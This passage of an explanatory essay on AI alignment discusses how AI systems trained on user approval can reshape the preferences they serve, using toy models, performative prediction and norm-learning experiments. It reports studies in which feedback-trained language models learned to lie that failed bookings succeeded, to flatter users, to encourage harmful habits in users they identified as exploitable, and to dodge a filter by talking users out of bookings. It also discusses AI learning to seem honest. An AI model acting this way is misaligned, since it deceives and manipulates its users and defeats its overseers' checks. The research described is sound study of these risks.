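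Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman also co-wrote *Full-Stack Alignment* with many others. The paper tries to say more about what makes one value "wiser" than another. A value might improve on another by correcting an error or filling a gap in it. For example, when honesty conflicts with tact, respect for the other person might explain when each should come first. With a standard like this, participants can give reasons for an arrow, and a majority can be wrong about its direction. The standard comes from a theory of how values improve, which the paper compares to a grammar that limits how people express values without choosing the values for them. The comparison seems too modest, since a believer who thinks that scripture can't be improved on would reject the grammar as well. *Full-Stack Alignment* leaves open whether the method would work for larger and more diverse populations, and what mathematical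 guarantees it could offer.

### Norms that people could accept

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer negotiated norms because they doubt that people will ever agree on one scale for ranking everything an AI might do. Under such norms, self-driving cars would follow the rules of the road, and a writing assistant might let authors refuse to have their work copied, even if most users wanted the copies. If a disagreement does little harm to outsiders, each party can run its own system.

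People will often fail to agree, or never get the chance to negotiate. In those cases, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have the AI follow the norms that people *would* agree on, which again relies on idealisation. This raises the question of what makes an agreement, real or hypothetical, worth following.

One answer is that everyone gains from it compared with having no agreement. In the example of the farm and the town, say that without a deal the farm would earn 2 million a year from the water and the town 6 million. By sharing the reservoir sensibly, they could earn 12 million between them, which is 4 million more. If they split the extra equally and add it to what each would earn alone, the farm gets 4 million and the town 8 million.

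But suppose the town could close a gate at no cost to itself and leave the farm with nothing. The deal now brings 6 million more than having no deal, and splitting that equally gives the farm 3 million and the town 9 million. The town gains another million just because it can make a threat, much as people who wanted to hurt others gained power from the random draw. Theories of this kind therefore require the bargaining to start from a fair position, and the fairness of that position has to be defined independently of the agreement it is supposed to explain.

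Zhi-Xuan and colleagues lean towards a second answer, taken from the philosophers John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon. People should recognise one another as reasonable, and justify norms to each other on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. If being reasonable only meant being regarded as reasonable by other reasonable people, this answer would have the same problems as mutual recognition. But Scanlon's test can instead depend on reasons that people already have, whether or not anyone acknowledges them. A farmer, for example, can reject a norm because it would ruin her. The hard part is deciding which reasons are strong enough to justify a veto. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave the conditions for a fair agreement to future work.

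They add that if AI is to follow norms we would collectively endorse, we should make sure there is a "we" to endorse them. In the valley, an agreement between the farm and the town could leave a fishing village at the river's mouth without water. The village can object only if somebody has counted it among the parties, and the farm and the town might both prefer to leave it out.

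## An AI trained on the reactions of users it influences

A chatbot that learns from its users' reactions may have influenced what those users want, because they may have spent months talking to it. The farm and the town didn't raise this problem, since their wants didn't come from the AI systems dividing their water.

Companies have good reasons to train on such reactions anyway. Annotators have to be paid, while users press a thumbs-up button for free, and users have a reason to return to a model that pleases them. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Over 15 generations, the team deployed a model, collected conversations, trained other models to predict which replies people would find engaging, and used those predictions to train the next generation. Trained annotators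 supplied most of the signal. The team found users' own signals noisy and used only two of them, whether a user kept talking and whether they gave a thumbs up, to select training examples.

Seven of the eight models that Meta tested after the public launch raised engagement, and one raised a measure of engagement depth by 19.4%. Each test lasted seven days, too short to show whether months of chatting change what people enjoy.

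### A loop with one listener

Take a music service whose target is to play as much jazz as its one listener, Vera, wants to hear. In a given month it plays *θ* hours a week, and by the end of the month she wants

*y* = *c* + *eθ*.

Here *c* is the amount she would want if the service played none, and *e* is how much each hour she hears adds to the amount she wants. The service then retrains by setting next month's *θ* equal to *y*. Each run in the table starts at zero hours, except where Vera has no taste of her own.

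| *c* | *e* | Hours played, month by month | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0, 2, 3, 3.5, 3.75 | Approaches 4 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0, 2, 1, 1.5, 1.25 | Approaches 1.33 |
| 2 | −1 | 0, 2, 0, 2, 0 | Alternates forever |
| 0 | 1 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | Stays wherever it starts |
| 2 | 1 | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 | Never settles |

In the top row, the service ends up playing four hours, which is as much as Vera wants, and she would say she was satisfied if asked. But without the service she would have wanted only two hours, because the service created her wish for the other two.

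When *e* is 1 and *c* is 0, Vera wants exactly what she hears, so any amount is a fixed point, as any division of the pie was for three Xannons. When *e* is 1 and *c* is 2, she always wants two hours more than she hears, so no amount is a fixed point. When *e* isn't 1, the only possible fixed point is *c*/(1 − *e*), and retraining reaches it from any starting point if *e* is between −1 and 1.

So Vera's own taste anchors the target, which can have exactly one content, but the service still influences what that content is.

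### Stable predictions and good ones

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies loops like this one in general. A prediction is *performative* if it changes what it predicts. For example, if a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default, it charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank can retrain its model on the new defaults, but the new model will change the interest rates again.

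A model is *stable* if it is the best fit to the data that it brings about, so that retraining leaves it unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining leads to a single stable model if the data don't respond too strongly. Let *ε* be the most that the data can shift when the model shifts by one unit. The condition is

*ε* < *γ*/*β*,

where *γ* measures how sharply the penalty for error curves around its lowest point, and *β* limits how fast the slope of that penalty can change. If we penalise the music service by the square of its error, *γ* and *β* are equal, so the condition is that the size of *e* is below 1. That matches the table.

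Without such a condition, there may be no stable model. Suppose all drivers avoid a road when an app puts the chance of a jam at 50% or more, and all take it otherwise. An app that retrains each day on what happened the day before will alternate between forecasting a 100% chance of a jam and a 0% chance.

A stable model also doesn't necessarily have the lowest error. In an example from the paper, with numbers filled in, a coin lands heads 70% of the time if the forecast is 50%, and each extra percentage point in the forecast raises the chance of heads by 0.2 points. Retraining settles on a forecast of 75%, which is exactly right because the coin then lands heads 75% of the time. But a forecast of 83% gives the smallest average squared error, 0.1833 instead of 0.1875. That forecast is too high, since the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time, but the error is smaller because a more lopsided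 coin is easier to predict.

A system that seeks the lowest error therefore has an incentive to make people more predictable, which a system that merely retrains doesn't have. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives cases where retraining converges to the only stable model, and that model has the highest error of all. Perdomo and colleagues show that the stable and lowest-error models must be close together if the data respond weakly to the model and the penalty is well behaved. In general, though, the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that a stable model need not have the lowest error, a lowest-error model need not be stable, and there can be several stable models.

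With Vera, playing four hours of jazz is stable and leaves no error, but neither fact gives us a reason to think that it is good for her.

### Eight ways to score a changed mind

The music service changes Vera's taste without planning to. A system that planned ahead to maximise her listening hours would have a reason to change her taste, since every hour of music it played would make her want more.

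Micah Carroll and colleagues study planning systems of this kind in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. The usual model has a world the system can act on and one fixed *reward function* that scores what happens. They add the person's *cognitive state*, meaning their preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects their judgment. The system's actions can change this state, and each state has its own reward function, so the same person can score the same event differently before and after the system acts.

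In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want to see them and would rate seeing them at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates seeing more at 100. If the system then leaves him alone, he goes back to his old self. The original Bob would want the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he came to like them, while Bob the conspiracy theorist would want it always to show them, even if he stopped liking them.

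Someone has to choose which version of Bob does the scoring, and Carroll and colleagues compare eight choices. The table's third column gives the result if Bob starts out disliking conspiracy theories and uses the system for a long time.

| Notion of alignment | Who scores each moment | What happens to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at that moment | Converted | Favours turning people into ones who are easier to please |
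| Final reward | The person at the end | Converted | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Left alone | Locks in the starting views |
| Natural-shifts reward | The person they would have become without the system | Left alone | Gives no credit for helping people develop better preferences |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at that moment, provided the system hasn't changed how they develop | Left alone | May permit almost nothing |
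| Myopic reward | The person now, ignoring the future | Left alone | Misses delayed harm and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | One reward function chosen as correct | Depends on the choice | Someone has to justify the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every person they could become, each comparing the result with inaction | Left alone | Often permits only inaction |

Several of these correspond to methods in use. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time resemble real-time reward, because each click comes from the person as they are at that moment. RLHF resembles final reward, because annotators judge an answer after reading it, when it has already had its chance to flatter or mislead them. (Extrapolated volition is a kind of privileged reward.)

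Planning less far ahead can reduce a system's incentive to influence people, but it can also encourage clickbait. Under real-time reward, converting Bob raises the total reward only from the third step, when two scores of 100 outweigh the initial −100. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for people with two possible cognitive states, where the change is permanent. If the changed person would give higher scores on average than the original person ever could, a system that plans far enough ahead will change them. Clickbait, however, gets a click now and reduces users' trust in the service later, so only a system that considers later clicks has an incentive to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues note that this was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons.

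The paper concludes that each of the eight notions either tends to permit unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. Too much caution is a problem because people often want to be influenced, as when they hire a tutor or a therapist.

Cleverer mathematics probably won't help, for a reason they point out. Suppose every number in Bob's example stays the same, but the system can now get him to practise the piano, which he hates at first and loves once he can play. Most people would want the system to influence him in this case. Since the numbers are the same in both cases, no rule that uses only the numbers can permit the piano and forbid the conspiracy theories.

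### Models that learned whom to flatter

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models would learn to exploit their users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs up or down. Each round of training pushed the model towards conversations that got a thumbs up and away from those that got a thumbs down, and the next round started with the updated model.

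There were four settings, and the model learned a different vice in each:

- With users who wanted support for a harmful habit, such as drug use, it learned to encourage them.
- When a booking tool failed, it learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded.
- When users were unsure about trying something harmful, it learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- With users who asked political questions, it learned to agree with their views, however extreme.

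In these runs, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues then repeated the first setting with a mixed population, in which most users gave a thumbs down to harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% rewarded it, the model learned to recognise those users from their background notes and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Some notes hinted that the user was gullible, but the result held without that hint.

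Only the third setting has the full loop. Users who try the harmful thing enjoy it and then rate the rest of the conversation more highly, which Williams and colleagues admit is unrealistic. In the first and fourth settings, the model mostly exploits wishes that users already have, and in the second it hides a fact from them. The main reason to worry about these results is the 2%. To dismiss them, a developer would need to believe that hardly any real users reward bad advice, which seems optimistic.

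Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little change after this training, and no change when only 2% of users were exploitable. Larger models from another family, Gemma-2, learned similar behaviour.

A model can target certain users only if it can tell them apart from the others. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, trained a model on the emotional reactions of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They varied the share of these users from zero to 50% and hid this wish from the model. They then gave the model 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. Half of the posts came from people the forum had judged to be at fault.

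Before training, the model sided with 34% of the people at fault. Training without validation-seekers left that figure almost unchanged, but it rose by 3 to 4 points for every 10 percentage points of validation-seekers in the training population. The model could still distinguish people at fault from people who weren't, but it was more likely to side with both. Asking it to be honest hardly helped. Across the runs with at least a quarter validation-seekers, the rate of siding with people at fault rose by 11 points when they asked to be told if they were wrong and by 13 points when they made no request.

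When Zhang and colleagues let the model see each user's goal during training, the model again targeted particular users. It sided with at least 96% of users who said they wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became harder on the rest.

So the target's content depends on who is in the population, as Xannon's fair division did when Zaire brought his brother. A developer who recruits more lonely users, for example, could end up with a model that is softer on everyone without having chosen that. Zhang and colleagues recommend that developers report the mix of users as they would report a reward function. They also compared six published models trained for empathy with the models they were trained from. Five had become more likely to side with people who were at fault and had asked for honesty, though they also differed from the original models in other ways.

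### How far AI can move people

The outcome in the jazz example depends on *e*. Nobody has measured *e* for a chatbot in ordinary use, but several experiments measure how far AI can shift people's views when someone tells it to.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change with that of people who had chatted about something neutral. Ordinary people recruited online moved opinion by 4.7 points on a 100-point scale. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved it by 8.3 points, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

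Much of this advantage seems to come from speed. The debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words, while AI produced 294 almost instantly. AI limited to human length and speed did no better than debaters who had practised against it. In another experiment, AI raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

In experiments with 19,145 people, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that AI models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements (*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*).

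These conversations were all attempts to persuade. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, came closer to everyday use by giving 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation, which shifted opinion by the equivalent of 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't make people sit through an argument. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, also argues that the effects found in studies haven't appeared in the real world.

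These findings are reassuring about elections, but less so about feedback loops. A chatbot trained on approval gets little reward for arguing against its users. The models that Williams and Zhang studied learned to agree with people, and an experiment in which the chatbot disagrees can't measure how much a year of agreement strengthens a view. None of these persuasion experiments retrained the chatbot on the opinions it had changed.

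Small effects can also matter if they last. Suppose each hour of jazz adds only 0.05 hours to what Vera wants, but a fraction *r* of any change in her taste carries over to the next month. If her own taste is two hours, the loop settles at

2(1 − *r*) / (0.95 − *r*).

That is 2.1 hours if nothing carries over, 2.2 if half does, and 4 if 90% does, the same as when each hour had ten times the effect but none of it lasted. At 95%, the loop never settles. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that in earlier experiments with voters, about half the effect of a conversation remained after a month in Britain and a third in the United States. Those rates would keep Vera close to her own taste. But they describe views after people stopped talking to the chatbot, and daily habits may last longer.

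### Freezing preferences as they are

The simplest way to stop a system from creating its own target is to record what people want now and ignore later changes. The service would record that Vera wants two hours of jazz and always play two hours.

The philosopher David Lewis proposed in 1989 that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, which for him meant imagining it as fully as possible. Like Xannon's definition of fairness, this seems to let a drug change the answer. To avoid that, we can *rigidify* the definition, so that "we" refers to people with the dispositions we actually have. "Taller than Vera is today" similarly picks out the same height even if she grows. If Xannon rigidifies his definition, slipping Yancy a drug no longer affects how to divide the pie.

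However, anyone can rigidify, including Yancy after she takes the drug. She can then define fairness by the dispositions *she* actually has, and her definition will protect the drug's effects just as firmly. Lewis thought rigidifying made the worry harder to state but did not remove it.

The date of the freeze matters in the same way for an AI system. If the music service records Vera's wishes before it plays any jazz, the recorded preference is two hours. If it records them after three months of retraining, the recorded preference is 3.5 hours, which preserves the service's own influence. Developers who want to freeze preferences today would be freezing those of people who have already used recommender systems for years.

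Freezing also doesn't remove the incentive to influence people. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In it, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he would hate being one. A system that scores everything by his present ambition will push him to become a poet and keep him one, even though this makes him want to stop.

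The best-known objection is *lock-in*. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, who approves of his own unhealthy ways of thinking when a therapy chatbot first learns his preferences. The chatbot keeps encouraging them, even though he would have come to question them without it. Similarly, if people's preferences had stayed fixed since 1800, we would still have many that we are glad to have lost.

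One reply is to update the frozen preferences periodically. This works if people remain free to change their minds between updates, but fails if the system has kept their preferences from changing. For example, if Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist and the system keeps feeding him conspiracy theories, he will ask for more at every update.

It also isn't always a mistake to bind ourselves. In another of the paper's examples, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. If the assistant follows her present wishes when she later asks for a burger, it breaks the promise she asked it to make. But Alice chose to bind herself only about food, while freezing all preferences would bind people who never asked for it.

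The most promising reply is to include people's wishes about how they themselves change. Vera might want two hours of jazz and also want to discover music she doesn't yet like. A system that held both wishes fixed would have to let her taste develop. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't express such wishes directly and suggest adding them. Doing so would make lock-in less severe, but a system could influence these wishes too, and someone who wants never to doubt his views would still lock himself into them.

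### Scoring by what people would have wanted anyway

Instead of Vera's wishes on a particular date, the service could use the wishes she would have now if it had never influenced her. This target can still change as she grows up, moves house or falls in love. In the equation, the service would estimate *c* and update the estimate whenever events in her life changed *c*.

To do so, it has to separate *c* from *e*, which it can't do from the records of a settled loop. Once it is playing four hours and Vera wants four, its records for her look exactly like those for Walt, who has always wanted four and whom the service doesn't influence. The service could tell the two apart by playing less. If it cuts both to two hours, Vera's wish falls to three while Walt's stays at four. So a developer can sometimes recover people's own preferences, but only by experimenting on them, and only if the influence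 wears off when the system stops.

Even a perfect estimate leaves a choice about what "without the system" means. If the music service closed, Vera might listen to the radio, which would also shape her taste. For a child who learns to read with an AI tutor, the alternative could be a human tutor or no lessons, and she would end up wanting different things in each case.

Suppose we settle that question and the service plays Vera two hours of music. After hearing them, she wants three. If the service keeps to two, it overrules her actual wish in favour of the one she would have had without its influence. That may be right if the service tricked her into wanting more, but it seems high-handed if she just heard some good records.

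A third approach leaves the target alone and penalises influence. Say the service takes Vera's response into account when choosing how much to play, and tries to minimise

(*y* − *θ*)² + *p*(*eθ*)²,

where the first term is how badly it misses her wishes, the second is how far it has moved them, and *p* is the weight of the penalty. With *c* at 2 and *e* at 0.5, the best choice is 4/(1 + *p*) hours. A weight of 1 gives two hours, which happens to match her own taste. A weight of 3 gives only one hour, less than she would have wanted if the service had never influenced her. As the weight grows, the service approaches silence. This is the excessive caution that Carroll and colleagues found, and nothing in the formula tells us which weight is right.

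The penalty also treats all influence alike. Felix Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A designer could penalise only manipulation, but would need a way to detect it. Users' later approval wouldn't be a reliable test, because successful manipulation tends to earn approval.

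Telling people what a system is meant to do may help. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive on all 60 British policy issues in the experiment. People are still free to be persuaded after the disclosure. What to disclose is less clear when nobody intended the influence and the model merely learned that agreeing with users gets a thumbs up.

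### Written standards

A developer can also write down how a system should behave, so that the standard doesn't change whenever users do. OpenAI does this in its public Model Spec. The October 2026 version puts faithfulness to human intent first and also includes harm minimisation, honesty and human agency among its values.

Telling a customer that a booking succeeded when it failed is dishonest, however many thumbs up the lie gets. Intent is a less secure standard than honesty because a system can influence what people intend. When Vera asks for four hours of jazz, she means it, even if the system led her to want it. A standard that begins with her intentions therefore needs its other parts, such as respect for her agency, to limit how the system may shape those intentions.

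Filtering training data by a written standard doesn't ensure that the trained model will meet it. Williams and colleagues had a second model use written principles to remove harmful conversations from the training data. They also tried simpler instructions and a five-point scale of harm. Filtering often reduced bad behaviour, but no version clearly worked best. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned to be harmful from borderline ones that got through. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in that weather.

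Adding ordinary safety examples didn't do much better. Even when they made up to 75% of the training data, the model kept encouraging harmful habits, though it scored better on safety tests.

In these experiments, training still maximised users' approval, and the filter only ruled out some ways of getting it. A standard is more likely to work if it also determines what counts as success, so that an honest report of a failed booking scores well even when the customer is annoyed. The developer then has to judge answers against the standard, which takes more work than counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

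Users' reactions can also affect the standard, because the people who write it read users' complaints. If a company rewrites its standard to suit whatever users have come to like, it creates a slower version of the music service's feedback loop.

### Governing how preferences change

Since people's preferences will change whatever developers do, Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose setting limits on *how* a system may change them. The system would try to improve people's wellbeing as best it can estimate it, subject to five constraints:

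- *Inner coherence.* It shouldn't set a person's immediate wants, goals, commitments and values against one another beyond a set amount.
- *Reflective endorsement.* The person should be able to look back at the end and approve of what happened.
- *Bounded influence.* It may move their preferences only so far from where they would have been under some baseline, both at any one time and in total.
- *Epistemic integrity.* It shouldn't make the factual beliefs behind their preferences less accurate.
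- *Empowerment under uncertainty.* The less sure it is about what they want, the more it should keep their options open.

Reflective endorsement alone would permit Bob's conversion, because once he is a conspiracy theorist, he looks back and approves. Epistemic integrity forbids it because conspiracy theories give him false beliefs, but permits the piano story. The proposal can therefore distinguish two stories that had identical numbers, using a fact that doesn't depend on Bob's approval.

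Vera has no false beliefs about jazz, so bounded influence is the main constraint on the service. If the service may never move her taste by more than one hour, it can play at most two hours a week. The total limit applies to the sum of the shifts at every step, so holding her one hour above her own taste for a year, counted monthly, would use up a budget of 12. Kanwal and Tran don't specify the size of the budget or how to measure distance between preferences.

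They also don't settle on one baseline. In many cases it would be how the person would develop with minimal intervention, but for education it might be how a student would develop with a human tutor. They concede that a baseline of no intervention fails when people's existing preferences involve addiction, violence or discrimination, because it would protect those preferences from change. They conclude that we can't say which changes are improvements without further moral commitments, and they want designers to state those commitments openly.

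An AI tutor might leave a pupil in love with mathematics, and a betting app might leave a customer in love with roulette. Both people's preferences may have changed by the same amount, and both people may be glad of the change. Inner coherence counts against the app if the customer is losing money he meant for his children. If he is rich, has no other plans and knows the odds exactly, the only remaining difference is the baseline. A designer who allows tutors more influence than betting apps has already decided that mathematics is the better thing to love.

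## Values learned from approval: a social drive and populations of AI agents

Pupils often come to love mathematics because someone they admire loves it. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for ideas about how to make AI safe, thinks much of this learning comes from an innate drive, which he described in 2025 and calls *Approval Reward*.

Byrnes treats the brain as a system that learns to seek reward. Eating when hungry is rewarding from birth, and pain is unpleasant from birth. He thinks we also find it innately rewarding to sense that a friend, or someone we admire, has good feelings about us, and unpleasant to sense that they have bad ones. The effect is stronger the more the person matters to us. Byrnes attributes it to small groups of cells deep in the brain, though he acknowledges that neuroscientists have not yet found them.

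Imagining approval also brings a little reward. A teenager whose friends like baggy jeans can enjoy wearing them alone, because he half-imagines his friends seeing him. Byrnes thinks pride often consists of enjoying imagined approval, and guesses that some people picture how they look to others 10,000 times a day. The imagined observer can be someone the person will never meet, and *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, which considers giving AI a similar drive, includes Jesus and a cartoon character as examples.

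Approval also affects which of their desires people endorse. Suppose Nora likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If her friends admire walkers and laugh at bookworms, she will probably see walking as what she really wants and reading as a bad habit. If they admire readers instead, she will probably see it the other way around. Her urges are the same in both cases, so her friends' approval determines which one she wants to have.

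This matters for remedies that rely on what people want to want. For example, Yudkowsky's extrapolation procedure counts one of Fred's desires only if Fred would want it counted. If Byrnes is right, Fred's wishes about his own desires may largely reflect what his friends admire.

### Where approval gets its content

If every pupil at a school admired only what the others admired, they could all take pride in writing poetry, or all in skateboarding, and either outcome would sustain itself. Byrnes accepts that the drive allows such outcomes, and that people can come to care deeply about almost anything because others do.

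A reader pointed out a related problem with punishment. If people already punish what they dislike, someone can scold a liar to show that she values honesty, and her friends will approve. But if nobody had ever punished anyone, scolding a liar wouldn't show that she values honesty, so the wish for approval would give nobody a reason to start punishing.

Byrnes replied with a two-step story. Alice likes pizza, her sister Beth likes sushi, and their parents can order only one. Beth's campaign for sushi threatens to spoil Alice's evening, so Alice gets angry with her, whether or not anyone approves. People who see enough of this anger learn to read it as a sign of what someone values. Only then can a person win approval by getting angry at the right things.

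The process starts from anchors, which are tastes that nobody's approval created. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes two ways in which Bob might become a proud wine connoisseur. On the "person-first" path, he comes to value wine because people he admires think highly of it. On the "desire-first" path, he loves the taste, comes to admire other people who love it, and then takes pride in being the kind of person they would admire. If every member of a wine club had taken the person-first path, nothing would explain why they admired wine rather than vinegar. A founder who loved the taste would explain the choice.

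People's other drives only loosely limit what they come to approve of. Hunger gives everyone a reason to admire a good cook, yet religious communities also admire people who fast. Where the other drives have little influence, as with the cut of jeans, the style people approve of may depend on who wore what first. It also depends on whom people look up to. Byrnes notes that 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds.

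*The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* also argues that approval and disapproval have passed on norms since early in human history, by rewarding some behaviour and punishing other behaviour. But enforcing norms may not require a special drive. According to *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, people and other animals tend to like what is familiar. Ordinary behaviour puts observers at ease and makes them friendlier to the person doing it, while unexpected behaviour makes them uneasy. On this account, common behaviour wins approval partly because it is common, which gives history even more influence over the content of norms.

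### Doubts about building the drive into an AI

Byrnes expects that a future AI that learns much as the brain does would be ruthless unless its designers gave it something like human social drives. A wish for people to feel good wouldn't be enough, because a powerful AI could satisfy it by putting everyone on a heroin drip. Approval Reward might prevent this by leading the AI to take pride in honesty and in respecting people's wishes, but Byrnes isn't confident that it would.

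Designers can reward or penalise an AI only for behaviour that someone notices. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* compares penalising an AI for lying with penalising it for getting caught lying. The first sounds wise and the second foolish, but they are the same policy, because only detected lies can be penalised. Byrnes sees a similar problem with approval. If an AI wants the approval of a man called Hugh, he expresses approval every time it succeeds, but the AI is honest in only some of those cases. Byrnes thinks it would probably learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest.

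Byrnes presents another doubt as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist says people behave well partly because they might get caught, but a far more powerful AI could make sure it never was, or could alter people's brains until they adored it. (The models trained on user feedback manipulated their approvers in smaller ways.) The optimist answers that pride works differently, since a man who wants to live up to what Jesus would think of him gains nothing by brainwashing anybody. Byrnes concludes that such motives can survive great differences in power but don't arise automatically.

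The optimist seems right about influence, since nobody can brainwash an imagined judge. But the judge also can't object when the AI interprets his views in a way that suits it. An AI that answered only to an imagined judge could gradually change what the judge demanded, like Kant's promiser, who decides for himself what his promise requires.

Byrnes also worries about values drifting as the world changes. He sees two options for designers and finds both unacceptable. Fixing some of an AI's values permanently risks lock-in, and those values may suit new circumstances badly. If designers fix none, they can't predict what the AI will eventually want.

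Byrnes's favourite plan uses the desire-first path. An AI that innately disliked confusion might come to take pride in honesty and clarity, much as Bob came to take pride in knowing about wine. The AI's pride would then be grounded in its dislike of confusion rather than in approval. Byrnes says he expects this plan to fail, but likes the alternatives even less.

Somebody also has to decide whose approval counts. Byrnes suggests that programmers could choose the people an AI admires, which parents can't do for their teenagers. Otherwise, an AI that spent most of its time with other AI systems might come to care more about their reactions than about people's.

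### A taboo on a harmless berry

Several experiments show how artificial agents learn norms from one another. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022), eight agents at a time move around a simple world eating berries worth 4 points each. They see only pixels and start without knowing the rules. One kind of berry is poisonous, and starting 100 steps after an agent eats it, berries are worth only 1 point to that agent. The delay makes it hard to learn which berry caused the harm.

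In one version of the game, the poisonous berry is taboo. Eating one marks an agent by changing its colour on the other agents' screens, but not on its own. Any agent can zap another, and the victim loses 35 points. The attacker gains 15 points if the victim was marked and loses 20 if it wasn't. A berry is worth about 4 points, so even apart from the poison, eating a taboo berry loses points on average if it leads to a zap more than about 11% of the time.

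Agents did better with this taboo than without it, even counting the reward they lost through punishment. They did better still when the experimenters added a second taboo, on a harmless berry. Köster and colleagues call this a "silly rule" and attribute its benefit to the practice it gives agents in punishing, a skill that carries over from one rule to another. Once agents punish reliably, others learn faster which berries to avoid.

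That is a reason for a group to tolerate some arbitrary rules while it is learning. But the experiment can't show how a group selects its rules, because the experimenters chose which berries were taboo and rewarded agents for punishing violations. It does show why enforcement is poor evidence that a rule is valuable. Eating either berry brings the same mark and the same punishment, so an AI that learned only from these reactions would give both taboos equal weight. It would have to learn something about the berries to tell the taboos apart.

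### Inferring rules from other agents' restraint

Agents can also infer the rules from one another's behavior. In an experiment in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024), agents gather apples beside a river. The apples grow back more slowly as the river gets dirty, and cleaning it takes effort. Each agent assumes that the others already know and follow a shared set of rules. When an agent sees another pass up an easy apple, the observer becomes more confident in any rule that would explain that choice.

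Suppose a newcomer thinks there is a 5% chance that a rule forbids taking apples from someone else's land. If agents are twice as likely to pass up such an apple when the rule exists, then each time the newcomer sees an agent pass one up, the odds that the rule exists double. After nine times, it is 96% sure of the rule.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan listed 68 possible rules and had three experienced agents follow five of them. A newcomer learned most of the five within 300 steps, whereas earlier methods that learn from punishment needed millions. The newcomer had trouble learning that farmers had a duty to pay cleaners in apples, reaching an average confidence of only 40%. A farmer had to chase its cleaner to pay it, and the newcomer often took a failure to pay as evidence that there was no such duty.

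The newcomer also learned many rules that nobody was following. The table gives averages at the end of runs in which the experienced agents followed different numbers of rules.

| Rules the experienced agents followed | Share of those rules the newcomer learned | Share of the newcomer's learned rules that were real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 6% |
| 2 | 82% | 12% |
| 3 | 83% | 18% |
| 4 | 83% | 22% |
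| 5 | 83% | 32% |

Some of the extra rules overlapped with real ones, and others came from coincidences. For example, newcomers concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% dirty. They had never seen anyone move then because the cleaners never let the river get that dirty.

In another experiment, six agents had limited lifespans, and an untaught newcomer replaced each one that died. The prohibition on eating too many apples passed down the generations even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but obligations died out even when agents lived for 600. All six agents could demonstrate the prohibition, but only two shared each role, so a young cleaner had just one older cleaner to learn from. Cleaning the river greatly helped the harvest, while some prohibitions made little difference. A rule's survival therefore depended more on how often agents could see others follow it than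 on how much good it did.

Finally, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan put three newcomers together with no established rules to learn. Each agent tried out rules at random, favouring those it thought more likely to exist. The others took its behaviour as evidence of a rule they assumed everyone shared, and became more likely to try that rule themselves. The agents eventually agreed on a set of rules, many of them silly. Useless rules could persist because the designers had penalised each agent for breaking any rule it believed in.

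In Armstrong and colleagues' example, a child who asks a parent which career to value may be deciding the answer while appearing to discover it. The agents here did the same on a larger scale. Each was gathering evidence about a set of shared rules that did not exist until the agents' guesses created it, and random choices determined its contents.

### Language models choosing a letter

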